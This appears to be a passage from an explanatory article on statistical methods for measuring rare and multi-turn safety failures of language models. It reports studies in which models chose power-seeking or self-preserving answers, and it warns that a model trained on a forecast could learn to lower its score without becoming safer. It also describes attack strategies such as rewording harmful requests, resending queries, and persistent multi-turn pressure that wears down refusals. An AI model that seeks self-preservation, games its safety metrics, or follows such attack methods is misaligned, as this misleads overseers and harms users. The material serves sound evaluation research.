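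Pilditch tried this on nine evaluations with about 200 items and ten responses per item. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned responses. The resulting scores differed from the full results by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The bounds in the previous section require evaluators to fix the number of tests in advance. Bayesian intervals in principle don't, because they depend on the prior and the data but not on the reason for stopping. Pilditch notes that this holds strictly only for a fixed prior, which optstop uses for groups but not for single items. The intervals can also be inaccurate even when the stopping rule is valid. In simulations of pass-fail data, the 94% intervals from optstop's group model contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

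Optstop's settings are a poor fit for very rare failures. For numerical stability, its model for pass-fail data keeps each item's rate between 0.25% and 99.75%, so its lowest possible estimate would be 25 times the chatbot's true failure rate of 1 in 10,000. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop requires an interval five times narrower than usual, but that interval is still one percentage point wide, which is 100 times the chatbot's rate. This stricter requirement is meant for rare successes on hard tasks, so it applies only near 0%. It would not apply to a model that is safe 99.99% of the time if the evaluator scored safe responses as 1 and unsafe ones as 0.

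Stopping a group early can also leave some prompts untested. In three of the nine evaluations, which used continuous scores, optstop stopped after 54 to 142 responses, before it had tried all 200 items. This did little harm to the average scores, but a safety evaluation could miss the few prompts that cause most failures. The group estimate describes the average over the items in the test, so evaluators can't use its interval unchanged for a claim about unseen prompts.

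### How much the answer depends on priors and groupings

A common objection to hierarchical models is that analysts can influence the answer through their choice of priors. Luettgau and colleagues reply that readers can criticise priors that are stated, and that it is often unreasonable to treat all performance levels as equally likely. They also recommend checking what results a statistical model predicts before fitting it to any data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* instead uses broad priors on performance, so that the data determine the result as far as possible. Some evaluators still prefer methods without priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) adopts such methods for small evaluations, but concedes that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian intervals.

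A prior can distort results even when it is disclosed, and priors that sound mild can be strong. In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, the prior on how much domains differ puts 95% of its weight on standard deviations equivalent to less than about 5 percentage points for rates near 50%. The two domains turned out to be 37 points apart, and the data easily overrode the prior because there were thousands of items. If there were only five prompts per risk category, as in Broadwater's test, the same prior could pull the estimated rate for a category with a serious problem most of the way back to the average.

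By contrast, Bowyer and colleagues' prior for d favors larger values of ρ. It gives only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that ρ is below 0.1, although Miller's figures for RACE-H imply a value of roughly 0.09. With little data, this prior will tend to make intervals too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow. Llewellyn and colleagues varied the prior for the number of groups and found that the results changed only under particularly informative priors. Evaluators with few failures should run the same check, because they may not have enough data to correct a bad prior.

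The choice of grouping can matter more. Llewellyn and colleagues ran their method with two kinds of embedding. For Pythia on one set of attacks, one embedding gave a rate of 67% (interval 64% to 69%) and the other gave 73% (70% to 76%). The intervals don't overlap, so neither reflects the uncertainty about how to group the prompts.

Methods without priors have the same weakness. Suppose the nine failing prompts in the earlier example are all five prompts in one of the 18 risk categories and four of the five in another. Clustering by prompt gave a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, but clustering by category gives 6.7. Clustering by prompt is the better choice if the claim covers new prompts in the same 18 categories. If the claim also covers kinds of risk that the test left out, the categories are a sample too, and the larger standard error is more accurate.

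## Rare failures and the riskiest queries

An average failure rate doesn't show how the risk is divided among queries, even with better margins of error. The invented chatbot's average of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every query has that risk, or that 1 query in 1,000 has a 10% risk and the rest have none.

A test with one response per query can't distinguish these two cases. In both, each randomly drawn query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a failure, so the results have the same distribution however many queries evaluators try. To find the risky queries, evaluators need to sample repeated responses to the same query.

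### What repeated sampling finds

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models, without any jailbreak, on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures whether models refuse such requests. For each request, each model gave one greedy response, always choosing the most probable next word, and then 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1. A grader model scored every response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

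| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the increase is from 5 queries to about 232. With few samples, it gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per query it gave them to more.

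The 74.0% is the share of queries with at least one response in 10,000 flagged as harmful, so the average failure rate could be well below 1%. The measure is also very sensitive to false alarms. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of queries even if every response were safe. But false alarms probably don't explain most of the increase. If they were equally common for all five models, Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% would limit them to about 1 in 50,000 responses, which could account for at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

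### Importance sampling

Even 10,000 responses are too few to measure a very small risk. If a query's risk is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 responses contain one failure on average, and often none. Measuring the risk to within about 10% takes a million responses. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events, to reduce the number of responses needed. They draw responses from a proposal model, a version of the target model that is more prone to the behaviour, and then correct for the difference between the two models.

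Let t(x) be the probability that the target model gives response x to the query, and u(x) the probability that the proposal model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. For k responses x₁ to xₖ from the proposal model, the estimate is

query risk ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × t(xᵢ)/u(xᵢ).

Each response x has weight t(x)/u(x). If the proposal model gives a harmful response 1,000 times as often as the target does, that response has a weight of 1/1,000.

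The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true risk. The proposal model produces response x with probability u(x), so the expected value of one term is the sum of u(x) × h(x) × t(x)/u(x) over all possible responses. The u(x) cancels, leaving the sum of t(x) × h(x), which is the target's query risk by definition. The proposal model must be able to produce every harmful response that the target can, because otherwise the sum omits some of the risk.

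For example, suppose the target's risk is 1 in 10,000 and half of the proposal model's responses are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 responses from the proposal model will be harmful, and the estimate will be 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. But 500 responses from the target itself would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

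Real weights are unequal, which can make the estimate unreliable. If half of the target's risk came from a kind of harmful response that the proposal model almost never gives, most runs would return about half the true risk, and a few would return far more. The estimate would still be unbiased, because the rare high values would make up for the many low ones. A good proposal model therefore has to fail in the same ways as the target, and making it more prone to harm can increase the error. Angell and colleagues compared several candidates on a tenth of the queries and chose the one that best balanced failing often with failing in the same ways as the target.

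With 1,000 responses per query, most of their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and they estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. It also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and for made-up facts, on 20 questions each. However, ordinary sampling can't confirm the smallest estimates. If 10 of 10,000 responses fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison leaves out queries for which ordinary sampling found no failures. Some of the reported risks are as low as 5 in a trillion, so the accuracy of those estimates depends on whether the proposal model covered the right responses.

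The method also requires the target model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because Angell and colleagues build the proposal model from them. Outside evaluators therefore can't use it on a closed commercial model without the developer's help. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid a separate proposal model by sampling only from the original model. As they sample, they regularly shift the sampling budget towards partly written responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with ordinary sampling.

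### How much the wording matters

Estimates that took less computation allowed Angell and colleagues to measure how a query's risk depends on its wording. They had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 queries, with no attempt to get around refusals. Rewording a query often changed its risk by several orders of magnitude. One query had an estimated risk of about 1 in 8 million for Llama-3.1-8B, while its riskiest rewording had a risk of 28%.

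The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so for 100 of the queries, Angell and colleagues also sampled 100 new responses to each original and to its riskiest rewording. The share of queries with at least one harmful response rose from 11% for the originals to 61% for the rewordings with Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% with Phi-4. A precise estimate of one query's risk is therefore weak evidence about the same request worded differently. Users who phrase the same question differently can face very different risks, and an attacker may need only a few rewordings to find a much riskier query.

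### Forecasting the riskiest query in a deployment

A deployment receives far more queries than evaluators can test. If the share of queries with a risk of at most τ is F(τ), and queries are independent, the probability that at least one of n new queries has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. For example, if 1 test query in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 queries does.

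Angell and colleagues tested this formula on their 7,725 rewordings. They used a random 30% as the evaluation set to predict the results for the other 70%, and the predictions agreed well with the actual results. This was an easy test, because practically every request in the 70% also had rewordings in the 30%. A more basic limit is that the formula gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest risk in the evaluation set, so it can't predict a query worse than any already measured.

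Jones and colleagues extrapolate beyond the highest measured risk. Their method rests on a single curve, Q(n), which is the risk that 1 query in n exceeds. All three of their deployment measures follow from it:

- The forecast of worst-query risk among n queries is Q(n) itself.
- Behaviour frequency at a threshold τ is 1/n, for the value of n at which Q(n) equals τ.
- Aggregate risk comes from a simulation. It draws n query risks, using measured values for common queries and forecasts for the rarest ones, and calculates the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

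To estimate the curve, evaluators first measure the risk p of each of m test queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with the risk, from minus infinity at p = 0 to plus infinity at p = 1, so extrapolation can't produce a probability above 1.

The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many different distributions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. If the type is the one called Gumbel, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, once ψ is high enough:

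log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores by least squares. S is about 1/1,000 at the highest of 1,000 scores, about 2/1,000 at the next, and so on. To forecast the score that 1 query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Converting this score back to a probability gives Q(n).

Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that the scores belong to the Gumbel type, since theory alone doesn't establish this. Under the scaling laws of training, the logarithm of a model's average error falls steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Searching more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected similar behaviour and then checked it against data.

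### A worked example

Suppose evaluators want to forecast one particular kind of failure, much rarer than the chatbot's 1 in 10,000, and measure its risk for 1,000 queries. The fitted line is log S = −5.68ψ − 19.52. It passes through a risk of 1 in a million for the top 1 in 100 queries, and 1 in 10,000 for the top 1 in 1,000. Each further factor of ten in n adds about 0.41 to the score:

| One query in | Score ψ | Risk that it exceeds |
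|---|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (edge of the test) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% |
| 25 million | −0.44 | 21% |

With one response per query, this test would almost certainly have found no failures. Yet the riskiest query in a week of 25 million is forecast to produce a failure about a fifth of the time. Read in the other direction, the line gives the behaviour frequency, which is about 1 query in 2.6 million for a risk above 10%. The chatbot would therefore receive about ten such queries a week.

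The rarest queries also raise the expected number of failures. The average risk of the 1,000 test queries is about 1 in 6 million, which would mean about 4 failures a week. The whole curve gives about 33, because most failures come from queries too rare to appear in the test.

All these numbers depend on the slope of a line through ten points. Even if the tail is straight, ten scores determine the slope to within about a third at best (one standard error). If the line's value at 1 in 1,000 stays fixed, changing the slope by up to a third in either direction gives anything from 6% to 43% instead of 21%. The example also extrapolates by a factor of 25,000, while Jones and colleagues tested factors of up to about 1,000.

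### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues' main test used requests for information about 19 chemical and biological topics. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each topic and measured the queries' risks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Sampling responses at this scale would have taken too much compute, so in most experiments "risk" meant the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly. They then used the risks of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

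They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores. The error measure is the average difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual risks, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Worst-query risk | Ten-point tail fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

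The tail fit was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. For aggregate risk, its average log error was 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit. The difference was larger for behaviour frequency, where the tail fit's error was about 0.8 and the log-normal fit's was 3.3 to 4.0. The log-normal fit probably does worse because its shape depends on all the test queries, most of which are ordinary and a poor guide to the tail.

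An average log error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by an average of about 3.5 orders of magnitude or more. These misses are less alarming than they sound because most of the probabilities were tiny. The average absolute errors were all below 0.02, and it makes little practical difference whether a risk is 1 in a billion or 1 in a trillion. But these averages don't show how well the method forecasts the high risks that would make a developer delay a release.

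A smaller experiment addresses that question more directly. Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions, and forecast the highest risk among up to 10,000 queries. The average log error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 when the highest risk in the test served as the forecast. When the highest risk was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast also exceeded 50% three quarters of the time.

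Jones and colleagues also tested a setting without attackers. They wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and measured how often the model chose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

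### What the forecast assumes

These tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries independently from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined the forecast's error with and without such favourable conditions.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the ten-point fit tends to give forecasts that are too high, even if the tail is perfectly straight. For example, the fit treats the highest test score as a 1 in 1,000 event, but the expected position of that score is further out in the tail, so the line rises too fast. For a deployment 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast equals the highest score expected in a deployment 4.6 times that size. By their formula, that factor is about 27 for the chatbot example. This bias may explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that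 remove the bias exactly, but the random error of a ten-point fit remains.

A tail that bends away from the line can make the forecast too high or too low, but a type of query that is missing from the test makes it too low. Suppose 1 chatbot query in 100,000 belongs to a type that fails half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of them, so the fitted line will almost certainly describe only the other queries. Yet the chatbot will receive about 250 of the risky queries each week and fail on about 125. More careful curve fitting can't fix this, because the scores of common queries may carry no information about the rare type.

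Schwarzer and Niekum also found that forecasts on real user messages were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and defined risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. In a related analysis of one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test messages, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A fixed safety margin therefore won't reliably correct the error.

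The formulas also assume that queries are independent draws. In real use, people copy each other's queries and send the same common ones. If only 1 million of the chatbot's 25 million queries were distinct, the forecast for the riskiest one would be 6.5% instead of 21%. But people copy a working jailbreak more often than an ordinary question, so the chatbot could receive fewer distinct risky queries and still fail many more times.

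Attackers also adapt, but the ones Jones and colleagues simulate don't. Aggregate risk assumes one response per query, but an attacker can send the same query again. If a query has a 1.7% chance of producing an unsafe response, sending it 100 times produces at least one 81% of the time. An attacker can also reword the queries that came closest to working, which moves later queries towards the riskiest part of the distribution.

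Any other difference between test queries and real ones can have a similar effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different highest scores in a large enough deployment. A developer can partly allow for this by setting an upper limit on the difference. If high-risk queries are at most ten times as common in real use as in the test, the developer can read the line at 250 million queries instead of 25 million. In the worked example, this raises the forecast from 21% to 36%. But the limit needs evidence, which is hard to find for queries nobody has seen.

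Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and penalise the model for the difference between the forecast and the actual highest scores. In a game where users try to extract a password, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On toxic WildChat messages, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets.

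The model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer. In the password game, for example, the score reflects only the first word of the reply, so a model could still reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. But some earlier training runs on WildChat messages had left the models unable to give usable replies. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well the approach would work for the largest commercial models.

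### Sampling the tail directly

Evaluators can avoid extrapolation by searching for the rare queries and correcting the estimate for the search, much as importance sampling does for responses. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer to extrapolate because such methods deliberately cause many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. This objection is strong for an agent with access to real systems but weaker for text that only a grader will read.

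Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that needs only a model's responses, not its weights. They study extremely long responses, which waste computing power but aren't usually unsafe. They start with 1,000 computer-generated prompts and keep the 100 that lead to the longest responses. They then vary these prompts in small steps, accepting only changes that keep the response above the minimum length in that top tenth, until they have 1,000 prompts again. Each repetition moves the search to responses that are ten times rarer.

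For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, three repetitions raised the minimum length to 8,118 tokens (words or pieces of words). About a third of the final group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 responses. Direct sampling with the same number would have found only about one that long. Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four cases and the results agreed well, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes a related approach but searches among a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, so it does require access to the model.

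The resulting probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts. Eshra and colleagues generated these prompts with help from a second language model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the probability of an extremely long response was 55% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with its safety filter, which suggests that they bear little resemblance to ordinary messages. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

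## From single turns to whole conversations

The forecasts in the previous section treat queries as separate draws. In a conversation, the model's earlier responses become part of each new query, so one response can change the risk of the next. Session risk, the probability that a session contains at least one unsafe response, therefore depends on how the risk changes from turn to turn.

### Turn hazards and session risk

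The hazard of turn t, written h_t, is the probability that its response is unsafe, given that every earlier response in the session was safe. A session gets through turn 1 without a failure with probability 1 − h₁. It gets through turns 1 and 2 with probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂), because h₂ describes only the sessions that were safe at turn 1. Continuing to the last turn gives

session risk = 1 − ∏(1 − h_t),

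where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all turns. This resembles the earlier formula for independent failures, but it doesn't assume independence, because each hazard already takes the earlier turns into account. In return, evaluators have to measure the hazards in sessions that have reached each turn without a failure.

*TAF-MED* tested eight models in 4,000 three-turn medical conversations, and 26.4% of first responses were unsafe. Of the conversations with a safe first response, 53.7% failed at the second turn, and 16.6% of the remainder failed at the third. The formula gives a session risk of 71.6%, which matches the share of failed conversations in the data to one decimal place. The match isn't exact because the hazards leave out 31 conversations with a borderline first response. Using the first-turn rate for all three turns would give only 60%. Using the overall unsafe rates at each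 turn (26.4%, 63.0% and 53.1%) would give 87%, because those rates include conversations that had already failed.

First-turn results can also rank models in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed less often than GPT-5.4 Mini on the first turn (25.8% compared with 33.8%), but it gave an unsafe response in 97.2% of conversations, compared with 80.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

The gap can grow in longer sessions. Suppose a model has a first-turn hazard of 0.1%. In one case the hazard stays constant for 50 turns, and in the other it doubles every ten turns:

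| Turns | Constant hazard | Session risk so far | Doubling hazard | Session risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 11–20 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| 21–30 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| 31–40 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| 41–50 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 26.8% |

A first-turn test can't distinguish the two cases, because they are identical until turn 11. With 100,000 first-turn tests, evaluators would expect 100 failures in either case. With only 100 complete sessions, they would expect about 5 failed sessions in one case and 27 in the other.

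### Differences between sessions

Differences between sessions have the opposite effect. Suppose 1 session in 100 has a hazard of 10% at every turn and the others have none. The average first-turn hazard is still 0.1%, but the session risk over 50 turns is only 1.0%, because most of the unsafe responses come in sessions that have already failed. A first-turn rate of 0.1% can therefore mean a session risk of 1%, 5% or 27%.

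Such differences also distort the hazards that evaluators observe. In this example, the risky sessions fail early and leave the group still at risk, so the average hazard falls from 0.1% at turn 1 to about 0.014% at turn 20, although no session has become safer. If the hazard in the risky sessions doubled to 20% from turn 11, the average hazard at that turn would be only 0.07%, still below its value at turn 1. A falling average hazard is therefore weak evidence that a model becomes safer during a conversation.

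Something similar may explain part of the fall from 53.7% to 16.6% in *TAF-MED*. By the end, 1,136 conversations contained no unsafe response, and three of the eight models accounted for 69% of them. But the users' questions also changed between the second and third turns, so the change in the mix of models isn't the only possible explanation.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) examines a milder failure, in which a model's answers become inconsistent, and reports large differences between conversations. Half of the conversations that drifted most had failed after about 4.2 rounds, while those that drifted least typically lasted 7.8 rounds or more. Drift is measured during the conversation, so these results don't show that evaluators could have identified the risky conversations at the start.

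### Sessions that end early

Real sessions have different lengths, and most end without a failure. Statisticians call a session that ends without a failure censored, because nobody knows what would have happened at later turns. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method in medical research, uses each session for as long as it lasts. It calculates the hazard at each turn by dividing the number of first failures by the number of sessions still running without a failure. It then multiplies together the values of 1 minus the hazard, as in the formula above. If only 200 of 1,000 sessions reach turn 40 without a failure and one of them fails there, the estimated hazard is 0.5%, not the 0.1% that dividing by all 1,000 sessions would give. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies this method to ten-turn dialogues, counting the first response that scores below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3 as the failure.

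To compare conditions, evaluators can model the hazard directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the regression

log(h_t / (1 − h_t)) = α_t + Xβ.

α_t gives each step its own baseline, X describes the experimental conditions and the model family, and β measures how much each raises or lowers the hazard. The event in this study is an agent's first "claim", which ends the episode. An agent that has made no claim by step 20 is censored.

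These methods usually assume that sessions ending at a given turn would have had the same later hazards as sessions that continue. This is doubtful for chatbots, since some users leave after a refusal while others stay because the chatbot keeps agreeing with them. If the riskier conversations last longer, their hazards overstate the risk if everyone continued for 50 turns. A claim about sessions at their actual lengths avoids this problem, because evaluators can count the share that failed.

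Even so, it is useful to know whether the hazard rises, because if it does, shorter sessions can reduce the risk. Microsoft temporarily capped session length for its Bing chatbot in 2023, after acknowledging that long conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone (Morrin, 2026, *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*). In the example with the doubling hazard, splitting 50 turns into five separate sessions would cut the chance of a failure from 27% to 4.9%. With a constant hazard, splitting them would make no difference. The benefit also depends on each session starting afresh, which may not happen when a person's problem continues from one session to the next.

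### Three ways for a session to fail

The simplest kind of failure is a single bad response that occurs by chance. A user who asks 50 unrelated questions in one session probably faces this risk, and the session is risky only because it contains many turns. In that case, the failure rate for single responses is a reasonable starting point.

Earlier turns can also raise the hazard. A user may repeat a request until the model complies, or the model may make a small concession and then build on it. A grader can still find the unsafe response, but evaluators have to test later turns to estimate how often it occurs.

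Finally, a sequence of responses can do harm even if a grader would accept each one. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which ordinary supportive replies repeatedly reinforce a user's psychological problem. For example, when someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) keeps asking for reassurance, giving it can sustain their compulsions.

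No way of combining turn scores can reliably detect this last kind of failure if the grader scores each exchange on its own. Suppose a person with OCD asks ten slightly different questions about the same fear, and the chatbot gives a brief, accurate reassurance each time. Another user asks ten unrelated questions before a holiday and gets equally brief and accurate reassurances. Every exchange in both sessions is harmless by itself, so the grader gives them all the same score, s. Whether evaluators use the average, the maximum, the sum or the output of a trained classifier, their rule f gives both sessions the same value, f(s, s, …, s), so it must either miss the harmful session or flag the harmless one. The hazard formula doesn't help either, because if no turn is ever marked unsafe, every hazard is zero and so is the session risk.

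Graders need to see the whole conversation to tell the two sessions apart. The grader in *TAF-MED* read all the preceding dialogue before it labeled a response, so its labels could reflect the context as well as the latest exchange. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' data, the average of a conversation's turn scores correlated at 0.87 with a separate score for the whole conversation. Turn scores can therefore be a good guide to most conversations, but even with a correlation this high, they could still miss the few bad conversations in which every turn looks fine.

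Evaluators also need to check that a session score measures more than length. A score that adds up small risks from each turn will tend to flag any long conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* therefore compares harmful sessions with benign ones of the same length, eight user turns each.

Some harm doesn't appear in the transcript. Morrin lists compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, and points out that two users can write similar messages in very different mental states. The paper therefore proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel about their beliefs and how strongly they want to continue, and following up on their sleep and behaviour.

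### Evidence that risk rises

In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges, but it gave no failure rates. In October, it reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on a new set of long conversations it had selected because they were likely to cause failures. Morrin describes a 40-turn evaluation from the same announcement. Its graph shows that the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

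OpenAI doesn't state whether the 95% refers to responses or conversations. If it refers to conversations, the risk of a failure in each one would be 5%. If it refers to responses, and failures occurred independently, 87% of 40-turn conversations would contain at least one. Neither figure would describe ordinary use, because this set, like others from OpenAI, consists of hard cases.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models in conversations of 51 replies, using two harmful requests, one about medical treatment and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier graded every reply. Depending on the model and request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. That share fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the 51st.

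These shares set a lower limit on session risk, but they aren't hazards, because they include conversations that had already failed. If only 15% to 44% of the last replies were safe, at least 56% to 85% of conversations contained an unsafe reply. For one of the two requests, 100% of Llama-3.2-3B's first replies were safe, to the nearest percentage point, but at least 78% of its long conversations failed.

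Salmani and Lewis call their results a proof of concept. They ran 2,500 long conversations for each combination of model and request, which gives precise estimates for those two requests but very little information about others. The results also don't show that length itself causes the decline, because the number of repeated requests and the model's own earlier concessions increase with length. More openly harmful messages from the user are an unlikely explanation, because the classifier generally rated more of the user's messages safe as the conversations went on, although a mild follow-up question can still pursue a harmful aim.

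### Changing one message at a time

Evaluators can get better evidence about causes by copying a conversation, changing one message and letting both copies continue. Weilnhammer and colleagues did this in SIM-VAIL, their system for testing chatbots with simulated users. They created 30 users by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six intentions, such as seeking validation or help with a risky action. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, producing 810 conversations of at most ten turns. Another language model scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

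The average score rose as conversations progressed, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The test may understate this rise because the simulated user could end a conversation once it judged that the chatbot had failed, so later turns come disproportionately from conversations that were going well. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation, and recovery after a rise. Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same developer, except for Grok.

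In the experiment, researchers replaced the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale of concern with a calmer version. The chatbot's next reply became less concerning, and over five further turns the scores averaged about 0.4 points lower than in unchanged copies of the conversations. This is direct evidence that failures within a session aren't independent, because one bad reply makes later ones worse. The effect is modest, though, and it applies to conversations that had already reached a high score.

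Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, studied the user's side of the conversation. They ran each conversation up to a chosen point, such as the chatbot's first refusal, and then continued copies of it with different replies from a simulated teenager. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which has 106 basic scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17 and 983 variants of them. The researchers produced 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots, half of them with standing instructions that told the chatbot it was talking to a teenager.

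Without those instructions, user pushback against a refusal or other limit raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental health diagnoses and 9.7 for medication advice. When users turned down outside help, the failure rate for emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the instructions and 1.6 points with them. The hazard at the next turn therefore depends on what the user does, so two groups of users can have different session risks with the same model even if they start with the same questions.

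These comparisons include only conversations that reached the chosen point. If a chatbot never refuses, for example, the teenager has no refusal to push back against, so the comparisons exclude those conversations. The results show how well a chatbot keeps a limit after setting one, and a model could do well while rarely setting limits.

*SAFE-Teen* reports headline failure rates of 43.3% without the instructions and 24.9% with them, which are easy to misread as shares of conversations. Mock and colleagues counted each of 22 safety criteria as failed in a scenario if the chatbot failed it in any of the scenario's variants. There are about nine variants per scenario, so if the chatbot had an independent 6% chance of failing a criterion in each one, the criterion would count as failed 43% of the time. In the comparison between accepting and declining help, where the rates describe individual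 branches, the failure rates without the instructions were only 19.9% and 23.7%.

Whether a later recovery should cancel a failure depends on the harm. In *TAF-MED*, 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second response returned to a safe one at the third turn, but the user had already received the unsafe medical guidance. If a model briefly encourages a false belief and then corrects it, counting the session as a failure may be too strict.

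### Bounds on a defined set of conversations

Evaluators can avoid modelling the dependence between turns by treating each conversation as a single trial. They define a probability distribution over conversations, draw some at random, run each one from start to finish and record whether it failed. The turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way, because only the conversations have to be independent.

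Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, developed this approach into a method called C3LLM. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they had language models write related but less openly harmful queries, and kept 100 of them. They linked queries with similar meanings in a graph. They then defined several ways to draw random sequences of queries, some of which ignored the links, some of which followed them, and some of which adapted to the model's refusals. A conversation counted as a failure if GPT-4o judged that any response revealed the harmful information.

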